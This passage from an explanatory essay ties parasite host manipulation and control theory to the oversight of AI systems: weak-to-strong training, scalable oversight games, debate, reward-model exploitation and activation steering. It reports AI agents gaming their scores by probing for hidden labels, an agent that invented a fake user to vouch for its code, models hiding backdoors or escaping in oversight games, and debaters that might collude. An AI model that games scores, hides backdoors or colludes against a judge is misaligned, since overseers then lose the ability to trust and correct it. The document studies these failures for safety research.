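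The lines diverged in the expected direction. But uninfected copepods from the different lines also differed in activity, even though she had designed the score to avoid selecting for activity itself. At least part of the "resistance" was therefore a change in the copepods' normal behaviour rather than in how strongly the tapeworm affected them. The differences between lines were not clearly larger in infected copepods than in uninfected ones (p = 0.07).

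Selection lasted only three generations, and it was limited to males because females are too opaque to check for tapeworms. Stronger or longer selection might have produced real resistance. Still, changing an animal's default behavior may be an easier first step than blocking the parasite's signal.

She also ran the reverse experiment, breeding tapeworms for stronger or weaker manipulation. Del Giudice reports that this trait was highly heritable and responded quickly to selection. The two experiments don't allow a fair comparison of speed, but together they suggest that the tapeworm's manipulation can evolve faster than the copepod's resistance.

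### Why hosts often stay vulnerable

The parasite has much more to lose than its hosts. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* reproduces only in birds, so one that never gets out of its copepod or stickleback leaves no offspring. Every tapeworm that reproduces has got past the defences of both hosts, but most copepods and sticklebacks may never meet the parasite.

A defence benefits a host only if, on average, it saves more offspring than the host loses by maintaining it. If a parasite infects 30% of hosts and prevents every infected one from breeding, a perfect defence is worth having even if it reduces each host's offspring by just under 30%. If the parasite infects only 1%, the reduction must be less than 1%. Infection rates can change this much within a few years. At the lagoon in northern Germany that supplied the tapeworms for the copepod experiments, more than 30% of sticklebacks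 were once infected, but by 2015 the figure was below 1%. After such a drop, a defence that had increased a host's average number of offspring could have begun to reduce it.

Del Giudice gives two more reasons why selection for resistance may be weak. A parasite that kills its host only after the host has bred barely reduces the host's number of offspring. And most ant workers do not breed, so losing one does the colony little harm unless the infection spreads. This might help explain why so many of the most dramatic cases involve ants, but nobody has compared social insects with their solitary relatives to test this.

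### The parasites that failed

Del Giudice cites an estimate that manipulation has evolved independently at least 20 times. We can't calculate a success rate from the known cases, because any parasite species that depended on steering its host and couldn't do it would have died out. Nobody knows how many lineages could have benefited from manipulation but never evolved it, or evolved it but were later defeated by host resistance.

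Researchers' choice of species narrows the evidence further. Poulin and Maure found that 34% of 126 recent studies of manipulation by worms covered just two genera, *Polymorphus* and *Pomphorhynchus*, and that 39% used a single genus of host, *Gammarus*. Both worm genera were already known to manipulate their hosts. Parasites with no visible effect attract less attention, and studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

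Living parasites are therefore evidence that a simple controller can steer a more complex animal, but not that a newly designed one probably will. Natural selection discarded a very large number of worse venoms in producing the jewel wasp's, while developers who want to control an AI model may get only a few attempts. To estimate how often parasites succeed at manipulation, researchers would have to choose parasite species by life cycle alone, before knowing whether their hosts behave oddly, and publish every result.

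## What control theory says about how simple a controller can be

The parasites in the earlier sections are simple controllers that work. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state, sets limits on how simple any controller can be. One of the best known is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby named in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

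### Counting disturbances and moves

Ashby describes control as a game. A disturbance takes one of several values, and the controller sees which one and replies with one of its available moves. Together they determine the outcome, as a row and a column pick out a cell in a table. Variety is the number of different values that something can take. Ashby assumes that if the controller always made the same move, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. The law then says:

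number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of moves

The proof starts with a single move, for which only one disturbance can lead to a given outcome. A controller with two moves can therefore bring at most two disturbances to the same outcome, one with three moves at most three, and so on.

Suppose sunshine can warm a greenhouse by anything from 1 to 8 degrees, in whole degrees, and the only control is a fan that cools it by 4 degrees. With eight possible disturbances and two possible moves, any way of running the fan leaves at least four possible outcomes. Running it only when the sun adds 5 degrees or more achieves this minimum, leaving the greenhouse 1 to 4 degrees warmer. Holding the greenhouse at exactly one temperature would take eight fan settings, but two are enough if the plants can tolerate any of those four temperatures.

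Ashby usually measured variety in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one possibility. The division then becomes a subtraction: three bits of disturbance minus one bit of control leaves at least two bits of variation in the outcome. The outcome can vary more than that. A fan that cooled the greenhouse by 10 degrees would also have two settings, but it could not reduce the number of possible temperatures below eight.

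Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and says that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers miss other ways to control a system. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it follows from how outcomes can be arranged in a table. The law can still rule out a design, but only after someone has counted the disturbances, and nobody knows how to count them for a living animal or a large AI model.

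### Complexity that does not count

Under the law, how simple a controller can be depends on how many things disturb the controlled variable and how tightly the controller must hold it, not on the total complexity of the controlled system. The greenhouse fan would need the same settings for one cactus as for a thousand species of orchid, unless the plants themselves changed the temperature.

A system's internal complexity can still matter indirectly. Ashby counts both noise inside the system and uncertainty about its starting state as disturbances. If cockroaches in different moods responded differently to the jewel wasp's venom, those moods would be disturbances for the wasp. But the venom seems to suppress walking in nearly all cockroaches, so most of what goes on in a cockroach's brain makes little difference to whether the wasp can lead it away.

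The law also allows a simpler controller if some disturbances lead to the same outcome without its help, which is called buffering. If up to *k* disturbances can lead to the same outcome under the same move, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of *k*. With thick walls, for example, the greenhouse might warm by 1 degree under any of the four weakest levels of sunshine and by 5 degrees under any of the four strongest. The two-setting fan could then hold it at a single temperature.

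*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements. This is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons, even though its surroundings vary in many more than two ways. The fly fungus similarly triggers a burst of walking, while the fly and its surroundings determine the direction (section three). Both the bacterium and the fungus rely on conditions in which a crude action usually has a useful result.

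### Borrowing the host's own feedback

Someone who turns a thermostat's dial from 18 to 22 degrees changes only the set point, the temperature the thermostat maintains, and doesn't need to know what is disturbing the temperature. Ashby also analysed this arrangement. If a device can hold an outcome at any chosen value despite all disturbances, whoever chooses the value has complete control over the outcome and needs only as many different signals as there are values to choose from. Choosing among four temperatures takes two bits, however much the weather varies.

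The thermostat still has to satisfy the law, so the required variety has moved from the person to the machine. Ashby made a related point about dictators when he wrote that Hitler, as a regulator, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". So any further control over events must have come through other people, who dealt with the disturbances themselves. The same is probably true when people control nation states (section one).

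Animals have many feedback systems that a parasite could use in this way. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) describes behaviour as a set of feedback loops that keep an animal in desirable states. A hungry animal eats until it has had enough, or searches elsewhere if there is no food. A threat sets off escape, which ends when the animal is safe. In many animals, dopamine signals how much food the animal is getting, and a low level leads it to explore further away. A parasite that changed such a signal could start a search without knowing where the food is, because the host would use its own eyes and memory to find it.

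The fish tapeworm that leaves sticklebacks hungry may work this way (section seven). So may the hairworm, whose mantis hosts move towards strongly polarised light (section five). The worm does not need to steer the mantis around each branch, since the mantis can do that itself. A parasite's control can therefore be open-loop even when the resulting behaviour involves plenty of feedback, because the feedback loop is inside the host.

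The disadvantage is that the host corrects only the errors it senses, so a mantis that has mistaken asphalt for water cannot correct that mistake through feedback.

### Whether a controller needs a model

A different result, the good regulator theorem, seems to rule out very simple controllers, but it is much weaker than the conclusion drawn from it in the original paper. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concluded that anyone designing a controller has to build a model of the system.

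Conant and Ashby call a controller optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. They prove that the simplest optimal controller always makes the same move when the system is in the same state. Its moves are then a function of the system's states, which they count as a model of the system.

To see why, suppose that in one state of the system the controller sometimes makes a move that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. This controller cannot be optimal, because making the more common outcome even more common would reduce the uncertainty. An optimal controller may switch between moves that lead to the same outcome, but switching has no benefit. Keeping only one of those moves leaves a fixed rule.

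By this definition, a fan that runs whenever the sun is strong is a model of the greenhouse. If leaving the fan off were always best, a fan that never ran would be a model too, because "off in every state" is also a function. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that optimal controllers with needless complications don't have to be models. The theorem also doesn't cover controllers that are merely good enough, as most parasites probably are. And a predictable outcome can still be a bad one, since a greenhouse that always overheats to the same temperature has an entropy of zero.

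*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to controllers with imperfect knowledge of the system, but it still describes what a controller does, not what is inside it. The version in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) gets closer to the ordinary meaning of "model" by requiring the controller to store a summary of its observations before it learns which goal it must pursue. If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest summary that still allows the best choices has to include everything the observations reveal about the system's state. A hairworm avoids this requirement because it always needs the same thing from its host. People who want an AI system to help with whatever they need next would find it harder to avoid.

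Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculated how much information an optimal rule for choosing actions contains about the environment. In an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, a fixed rule that is optimal for any reward that varies between states contains exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about that environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. Listing where every action leads from every state would take about 133 bits, even if each action from a given state always led to the same next state, so the rule contains far less information than a full description of the environment.

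Unlike Ashby's law, this formula includes the number of states. But Harwood and colleagues assume that all possible environments are equally likely, so a controller cannot rely on similar states behaving alike. Real animals are much more regular. A parasite can treat many brain states as one if the same chemical has the same effect in all of them.

### Beliefs in a doorstop

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every controller that keeps things within acceptable limits, optimal or not. The controller doesn't have to be able to observe its whole environment, as it did in their related paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). The theorem covers systems that change in separate steps and without randomness.

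Virgo and colleagues start by collecting combinations of controller state and environment state from which nothing will ever go wrong. This pairs each controller state with a set of environment states, and an observer can treat the controller as believing that the environment is in one of them. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the controller acts and receives new information, and that the controller can always be said to believe its goal is being met. Every good regulator therefore has a model in the sense that an observer can attribute such beliefs to it.

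The model may be trivial, however, so the theorem sets no minimum on how complex a controller has to be. A detective whose beliefs change with every clue satisfies the theorem, but so does a doorstop, which holds a door open and has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject the earlier conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the controller.

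### How much feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give a limit in bits. They measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of the system, and prove that

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

Here Δ*H*(closed) is the reduction in uncertainty a controller achieves with feedback, and Δ*H*(open) is the most that any controller could achieve without it. The last term is the mutual information between the system and the controller, which is how many bits of information the controller has about the system's current state. Each of these bits can reduce the uncertainty by at most one more bit.

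If a switch is equally likely to be on or off, a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone cannot make its position more predictable without looking. If the controller looks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off. But a controller that could push the switch to "off" would not need to look.

Jewel wasp venom resembles the push, so it can work without feedback. Feedback matters more when the system magnifies small differences. If uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step without new information, whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

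Touchette and Lloyd point out that low entropy is not enough for control, because a system can settle reliably into the wrong state. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider class of cost functions. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, notes that their analysis leaves out controllers that use memory or learn. This excludes any human supervisor.

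### When the agent works against the controller

Unlike sunshine, a person can deliberately work against the fan. Suppose someone in the greenhouse wants it hot and has a heater that can add 0, 8, 16 or 24 degrees. The four heater settings and eight levels of sunshine combine to make 32 different disturbances. Eight fan settings were enough to hold the greenhouse at one temperature against sunshine alone, but now they leave at least four possible temperatures. Every time the number of heater settings doubles, the number of fan settings must also double to hold the temperature equally steady.

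An agent that resists control is like the person with the heater, because its moves become disturbances. A more able agent can find a greater variety of moves that affect the outcome. The controller could ignore the agent's complexity while the agent was indifferent to it, but now that complexity matters.

The order of moves matters too. Ashby's law assumes that the controller sees the disturbance before it responds. If the person with the heater can wait until the fan is set, the controller loses that advantage. Conant and Ashby also distinguish controllers that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond only to the resulting error. For example, when cold air reaches a cow's skin, its body can start producing heat before its blood cools. A controller that detects only errors can act only after some harm has occurred, which is a serious weakness if an agent can do irreversible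 damage in one step.

Rare weaknesses also matter more when the controlled system resists. If a fan fails in one weather pattern out of a thousand, the greenhouse will seldom overheat, but a person who discovers a similar weakness can exploit it every day. A supervisor's average performance on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would do against an agent that looks for its mistakes.

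An agent can also interfere with what the controller learns. Suppose a supervisor relies on a report of whether a task went well or badly, and both outcomes are equally likely. An accurate report provides one bit of information. A report that is wrong 11% of the time, whichever the outcome, provides only half a bit, and one that is wrong half the time provides none. The most that feedback can add falls by the same amount under Touchette and Lloyd's bound. The AI agent that created a fake user to vouch for its code (section one) interfered with a maintainer's information in this way.

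The host's own feedback can also work against the controller. A host that has accepted a new set point uses its abilities to reach it, but one that keeps its old set point corrects for the controller's influence as it would for any other disturbance. By Ashby's law, the host can cancel that influence only if it has enough different responses to counter the controller's actions, which a more capable agent is likely to have.

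A controller does not always need a separate response to each of an agent's moves. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to watch and parry each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell stops many different attacks in the same way. Like the shell, cutting off an AI agent's internet access blocks many harmful actions without anyone having to predict them, but it also blocks useful ones, and a capable agent may find a way around it. The jewel wasp's venom instead removes most of the cockroach's moves, including running away.

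A controller with very few moves can be effective if it chooses well between them. A reviewer who can only approve or reject an AI system's proposals can turn every bad proposal into the same harmless outcome, in which nothing happens. Each decision requires at most one bit of information, but obtaining that bit may take great skill if the reviewer has to work out whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. Neither Ashby's law nor Touchette and Lloyd's bound measures that work, so we can't use them to determine how intelligent a supervisor has to be. Researchers have begun to test this by having weaker supervisors judge stronger models (section nine).

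## Weak supervisors that train or judge stronger AI models

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise an AI system that surpasses them at everything, but researchers can have a small AI model stand in for the people and a much larger one for the superhuman system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard form of this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023).

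The researchers first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, with some errors, and they trained a large model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

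When the student does better than the model that supervised it, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. That student makes 50% more mistakes than it would have made with correct labels (30% of answers wrong instead of 20%). PGR also becomes unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score changes the PGR by 50 points.

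### Results by task

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task: 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, chess puzzles, and reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train an assistant.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers |
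| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

For the language questions, the researchers added a training term that favours confident answers from the student, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term made results slightly worse for smaller students. It also relied on knowing that about half the correct answers were "yes", which has no simple equivalent for a task such as writing a program.

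OpenAI's 2023 announcement of this work, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, said that a model at the level of GPT-2 could elicit "most of GPT‑4's capabilities". That describes the results on the language questions fairly, but not the results on the other tasks. In chess, some large students trained by very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without that training.

Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers supervise AI, had the worst results. Training the student on the conversation text without ratings raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

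### Why a student can do better than its supervisor

Suppose a large model has already learned two unrelated ways of sorting answers, by whether they are true and by whether they are polite. A supervisor labels 1,000 answers as true or false and gets 60% right, with its errors scattered at random. Sorting by truth will match about 600 of the labels, and sorting by politeness about 500. Truth is clearly the better fit, and if the model learns to sort by truth from these labels, it will be right nearly every time, even though 40% of them were wrong.

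On this view the supervisor doesn't have to teach the student anything. It only has to point to something the student already knows. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this by using linear probes, simple formulas that read an answer off a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. Probes fitted with correct labels got 72% of language questions right. After the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels, probes fitted in the same way got 78%. Flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. (Section ten covers attempts to act on this internal activity directly.)

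Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how this could happen in small two-layer networks. They describe each input by *d* numbers and treat the concept a task depends on as one direction in that space. Earlier training has narrowed the strong model's search to *s* dimensions, and the weak model's labels let it find the direction within them. The number of examples this takes grows as *s*<sup>3/2</sup>, whatever the size of *d*. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, the strong model needs on the order of 1,000 examples, while a learner without the earlier training needs at least 10,000 (ignoring constants and logarithms).

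They also prove that the strong model keeps its other abilities, provided that it uses enough neurons for them. But they guarantee only that its error on the task will be no higher than the weak model's. Their result therefore explains how weak labels can bring out the strong model's knowledge, but not how it could outperform its supervisor on the task itself.

If a student model's gains under a weak supervisor come mostly from what the student already knows, a student with little training should gain nothing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 saved copies of one language model and 317 of another from different points in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised each copy with a model about a seventh of its size. The earliest copies did not outperform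 their supervisors. Later copies did, and then the improvement levelled off.

Copies did better as students when a linear probe could read the relevant concept from them more accurately. The relationship was strong, explaining about 90% of the variation in student performance in one case. This is less surprising given that the students were themselves simple linear formulas fitted to a frozen model, so they could use only information that such a formula can read.

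A student model can outperform its supervisor even if it saw no labeled examples of the task in pretraining. Burns and colleagues also used an old image classifier to supervise two newer vision models that had learned from unlabeled images. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time and the better student 64.2%, a PGR of about 42%. This partly addresses the worry that their language models did well only because they had seen similar questions and answers on the internet, though a future system's superhuman abilities might still be harder to bring out.

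### When the student copies the mistakes

In the example of truth and politeness, the supervisor's errors were random. Suppose instead that the supervisor judges answers only by politeness, and is still right 60% of the time because polite answers are true slightly more often than rude ones. Politeness now matches all 1,000 labels, while truth matches only 600, so the student learns politeness even though the labels are as accurate as before.

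Burns and colleagues confirmed that the kind of error matters. When they randomly flipped correct labels to match a weak model's accuracy, students did far better than the labels. Students barely improved on a supervisor whose errors they could reproduce exactly. The researchers also added a sentence giving the supervisor's answer to every question, which made the answer easy to copy. The performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to almost zero, and from about 80% to 5% with the method that encourages confidence.

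That test may be a better guide to the future than their main results. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, perhaps because a large model finds a small model's mistakes hard to predict. But future systems, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes.

More training can make a student copy more of its supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a student trained only to match the supervisor's labels would match them perfectly, errors included, and its PGR would be zero. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of simple image-processing networks. In these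 networks, when data are plentiful, the student first corrects wrong labels, but overtraining can then undo the gain.

Systematic bias also limits the student in the theory of Yao and colleagues. Their bound on the student's squared distance from the right answer contains the term 2*φ*²/*μ*², where *φ* is the largest systematic push that the supervisor's errors give the student and *μ* is how strongly the data pull it back towards the truth. Extra examples do not shrink this term, but halving the supervisor's bias would cut it to a quarter.

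A supervisor may also be unable to make a distinction at all. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes theoretical work on labels that omit directions the supervisor cannot represent. For example, someone who has never heard of a certain kind of security flaw will ignore it when labeling programs. Training on those labels doesn't teach a student model to penalize the flaw, even if the model can detect it.

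A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its value as a teacher. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that fit a linear formula to a fixed set of features. In the simplest case, the student's squared error is the error it would make even with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can reproduce. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second, because the student can reproduce the supervisors' largest error in the second case.

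Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data is not always enough to choose a supervisor. Two situations can look identical, including every prediction by every supervisor and student, yet require opposite choices. Some correct labels would resolve this. Needing them is tolerable when they are merely expensive, but a serious obstacle when nobody can produce them.

Agreement between supervisors is a common substitute for verified labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model that checks each step in reasoning about genes. Several automatic judges label every step, and the method sorts the labels by whether the judges agree on that step and on similar ones. This should help against errors that the judges make independently, but judges with the same blind spot will agree on the same wrong label. The judges also had the correct final answer to each question,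 which a person supervising a superhuman system might not have.

### AI agents work on the problem

In 2026 Anthropic gave this research problem to its own models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set up nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings. They had to make a student model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as possible, using a supervisor with half a billion. The student's task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, which is similar to the reward modelling on which the original methods did badly.

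Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods reached 0.93. It looked, without using any labels, for a direction inside the student that separates good replies from bad, and gave more weight to examples where this direction and the supervisor agreed.

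Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how well the two best methods worked on other tasks. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method depends heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

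A trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it used a different one, which had reached 0.78 on the original task. It is therefore unknown whether the best method works on a model of that size.

The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents discovered, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, since the researchers allowed only changes to settings there. But the agents always knew whether a new method had worked because they were scored against correct labels, which people supervising a superhuman system would lack.

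### Catching a stronger opponent

A supervisor can also judge a stronger model's behavior without training the model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how the supervisor's chances of success change as the gap in ability widens. Language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating is higher by *D* points, a player's chance of winning is

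*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots, and separate ratings for each side of each game. For every game, the researchers estimated how much a rise in general ability improves a model's play on either side.

The table gives their estimates of successful oversight when the stronger model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

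| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being identified until only one of five villagers is left | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the answer it has to defend | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would succeed 50% of the time by tossing a coin, which helps explain why Debate looks much safer than the others. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the supervisor and made little difference to its opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the supervisor because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Supervisors caught working backdoors about as often whichever model had written them, so the more capable models were not hiding them better.

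These estimates assume that people can supervise in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose that supervisors have a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents, that a point of general ability is worth a point in the game, and that the system they supervise is 800 points more able. Supervising it directly succeeds 9% of the time. With two stages of 400 points, each succeeds 50% of the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. With four stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. Dividing the gap into five stages would slightly lower the overall success rate. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single stage is usually best.

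The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that a model becomes trustworthy once its supervisor has won a game against it. The second assumption is very generous, because catching a model that hides a backdoor gives the supervisor a reason to distrust it but doesn't show how to make it fit to supervise the next model.

### Debate

A supervisor who only approves or rejects needs just one bit of information, but may need great skill to get it (section eight). Debate is meant to make that bit easier to get. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument can recognise it once the other model points it out.

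Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, in three short turns per side. People chose between two statements before and after reading each debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

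The improvement is smaller than it looks. People who read debates started below 50%, so guessing the second time would also have raised their score. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, and 92 people guessing would get at least 57.6% right about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that change is 1.0. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

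AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models answered most of the questions correctly without debate, so they were hardly weak supervisors on these questions. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a group, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened in more diverse groups.

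*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers one explanation for such mixed results. It studied code and logic problems, where a computer can check the answers, and found that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Where debate failed, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

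Very weak judges may do better when the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and give the judge the result. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but reduced that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from a single pair of models. The format also removes debate's main safeguard, the incentive for each model to expose the other's errors.

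### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model must meet a much higher standard to be used in training than to pass an accuracy test. Reinforcement learning changes an assistant until its answers score highly, so it favours any kind of answer the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues left this step out, so even a high PGR in reward modelling would not show that a reward model is safe to train on.

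Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers sensibly but gives the highest possible score to the other one, which is worthless. The model would look almost perfect in an ordinary test. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will be worthless about 1% of the time, but usually better than a single attempt. With 1,000 answers, the chance of keeping a worthless one is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. As the number of answers grows, the average score of the chosen answer keeps rising, but its real quality rises at first and then collapses.

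Reinforcement learning can find worthless answers that earn high scores in fewer attempts, because each time one does, training makes similar answers more common. The score is a proxy cue, like the polarised light that leads mantises onto asphalt (section five), but the training itself searches for cases where the cue fails.

The agents in Anthropic's study behaved in much this way, although they were searching for high scores, not training on them. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether their PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting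 submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic was able to detect and disqualify these entries because people could still follow what the agents had done. The researchers expect following agents' work to become harder.

Debate may reduce how much AI models exploit a weaker judge, but it has not eliminated the problem. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment they cite, training through debate led to less of this exploitation than standard training on an AI judge's ratings.

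### Models with reasons to mislead

The student in a weak-to-strong experiment has nothing to gain from its mistakes. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume in their plan that a model fresh from pre-training will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone. If that is wrong, a student could learn from the labels what its supervisor checks, behave well there and pursue its own goals elsewhere. Researchers could not detect this from PGR, which is based on average accuracy on questions whose answers they already know.

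Debate assumes that the two sides really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might instead work together to deceive the judge. For instance, two copies of the same model could both avoid mentioning a flaw to the judge.

In the oversight games, which are closer to the real problem, the stronger model works against its supervisor, but only because a prompt tells it to. Its backdoors were often obvious to people, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. Engels and colleagues suggest that training models to behave adversarially over time would make the test more realistic, but they could not do this because many of the models they used are proprietary.

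## Steering a large model by acting on its internal activity

Answers that only look good can mislead a supervisor who trains or judges a model by what it writes (section nine). In activation steering, a researcher instead adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activity while it runs, which changes its behaviour without retraining. Among the methods for controlling AI, this is the closest to what parasites do. The jewel wasp also uses venom to change the state of a cockroach's brain directly, without judging what the cockroach does.

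### Making and adding a vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the activation. Dozens of layers read this list in turn and add to it. Many concepts and character traits seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists.

To find the direction for cheerfulness, a researcher has the model answer questions under two kinds of prompt, one that makes it cheerful and one that doesn't, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector:

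*v* = (average activation, cheerful prompts) − (average activation, neutral prompts)

The subtraction removes most of what the two sets have in common, such as the subjects of the questions. When the model later answers something new, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* to each activation *h* at that layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* suppresses the trait.

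Suppose an activation had only three numbers, averaging (4, 1, 2) under cheerful prompts and (1, 1, 6) under neutral ones. Then *v* is (3, 0, −4). With *α* = 0.5, an activation of (2, 3, 6) becomes (3.5, 3, 4). The second number stays the same because its average was the same for both kinds of prompt. The added vector has a length of 2.5, about 36% of the original activation's length of 7.

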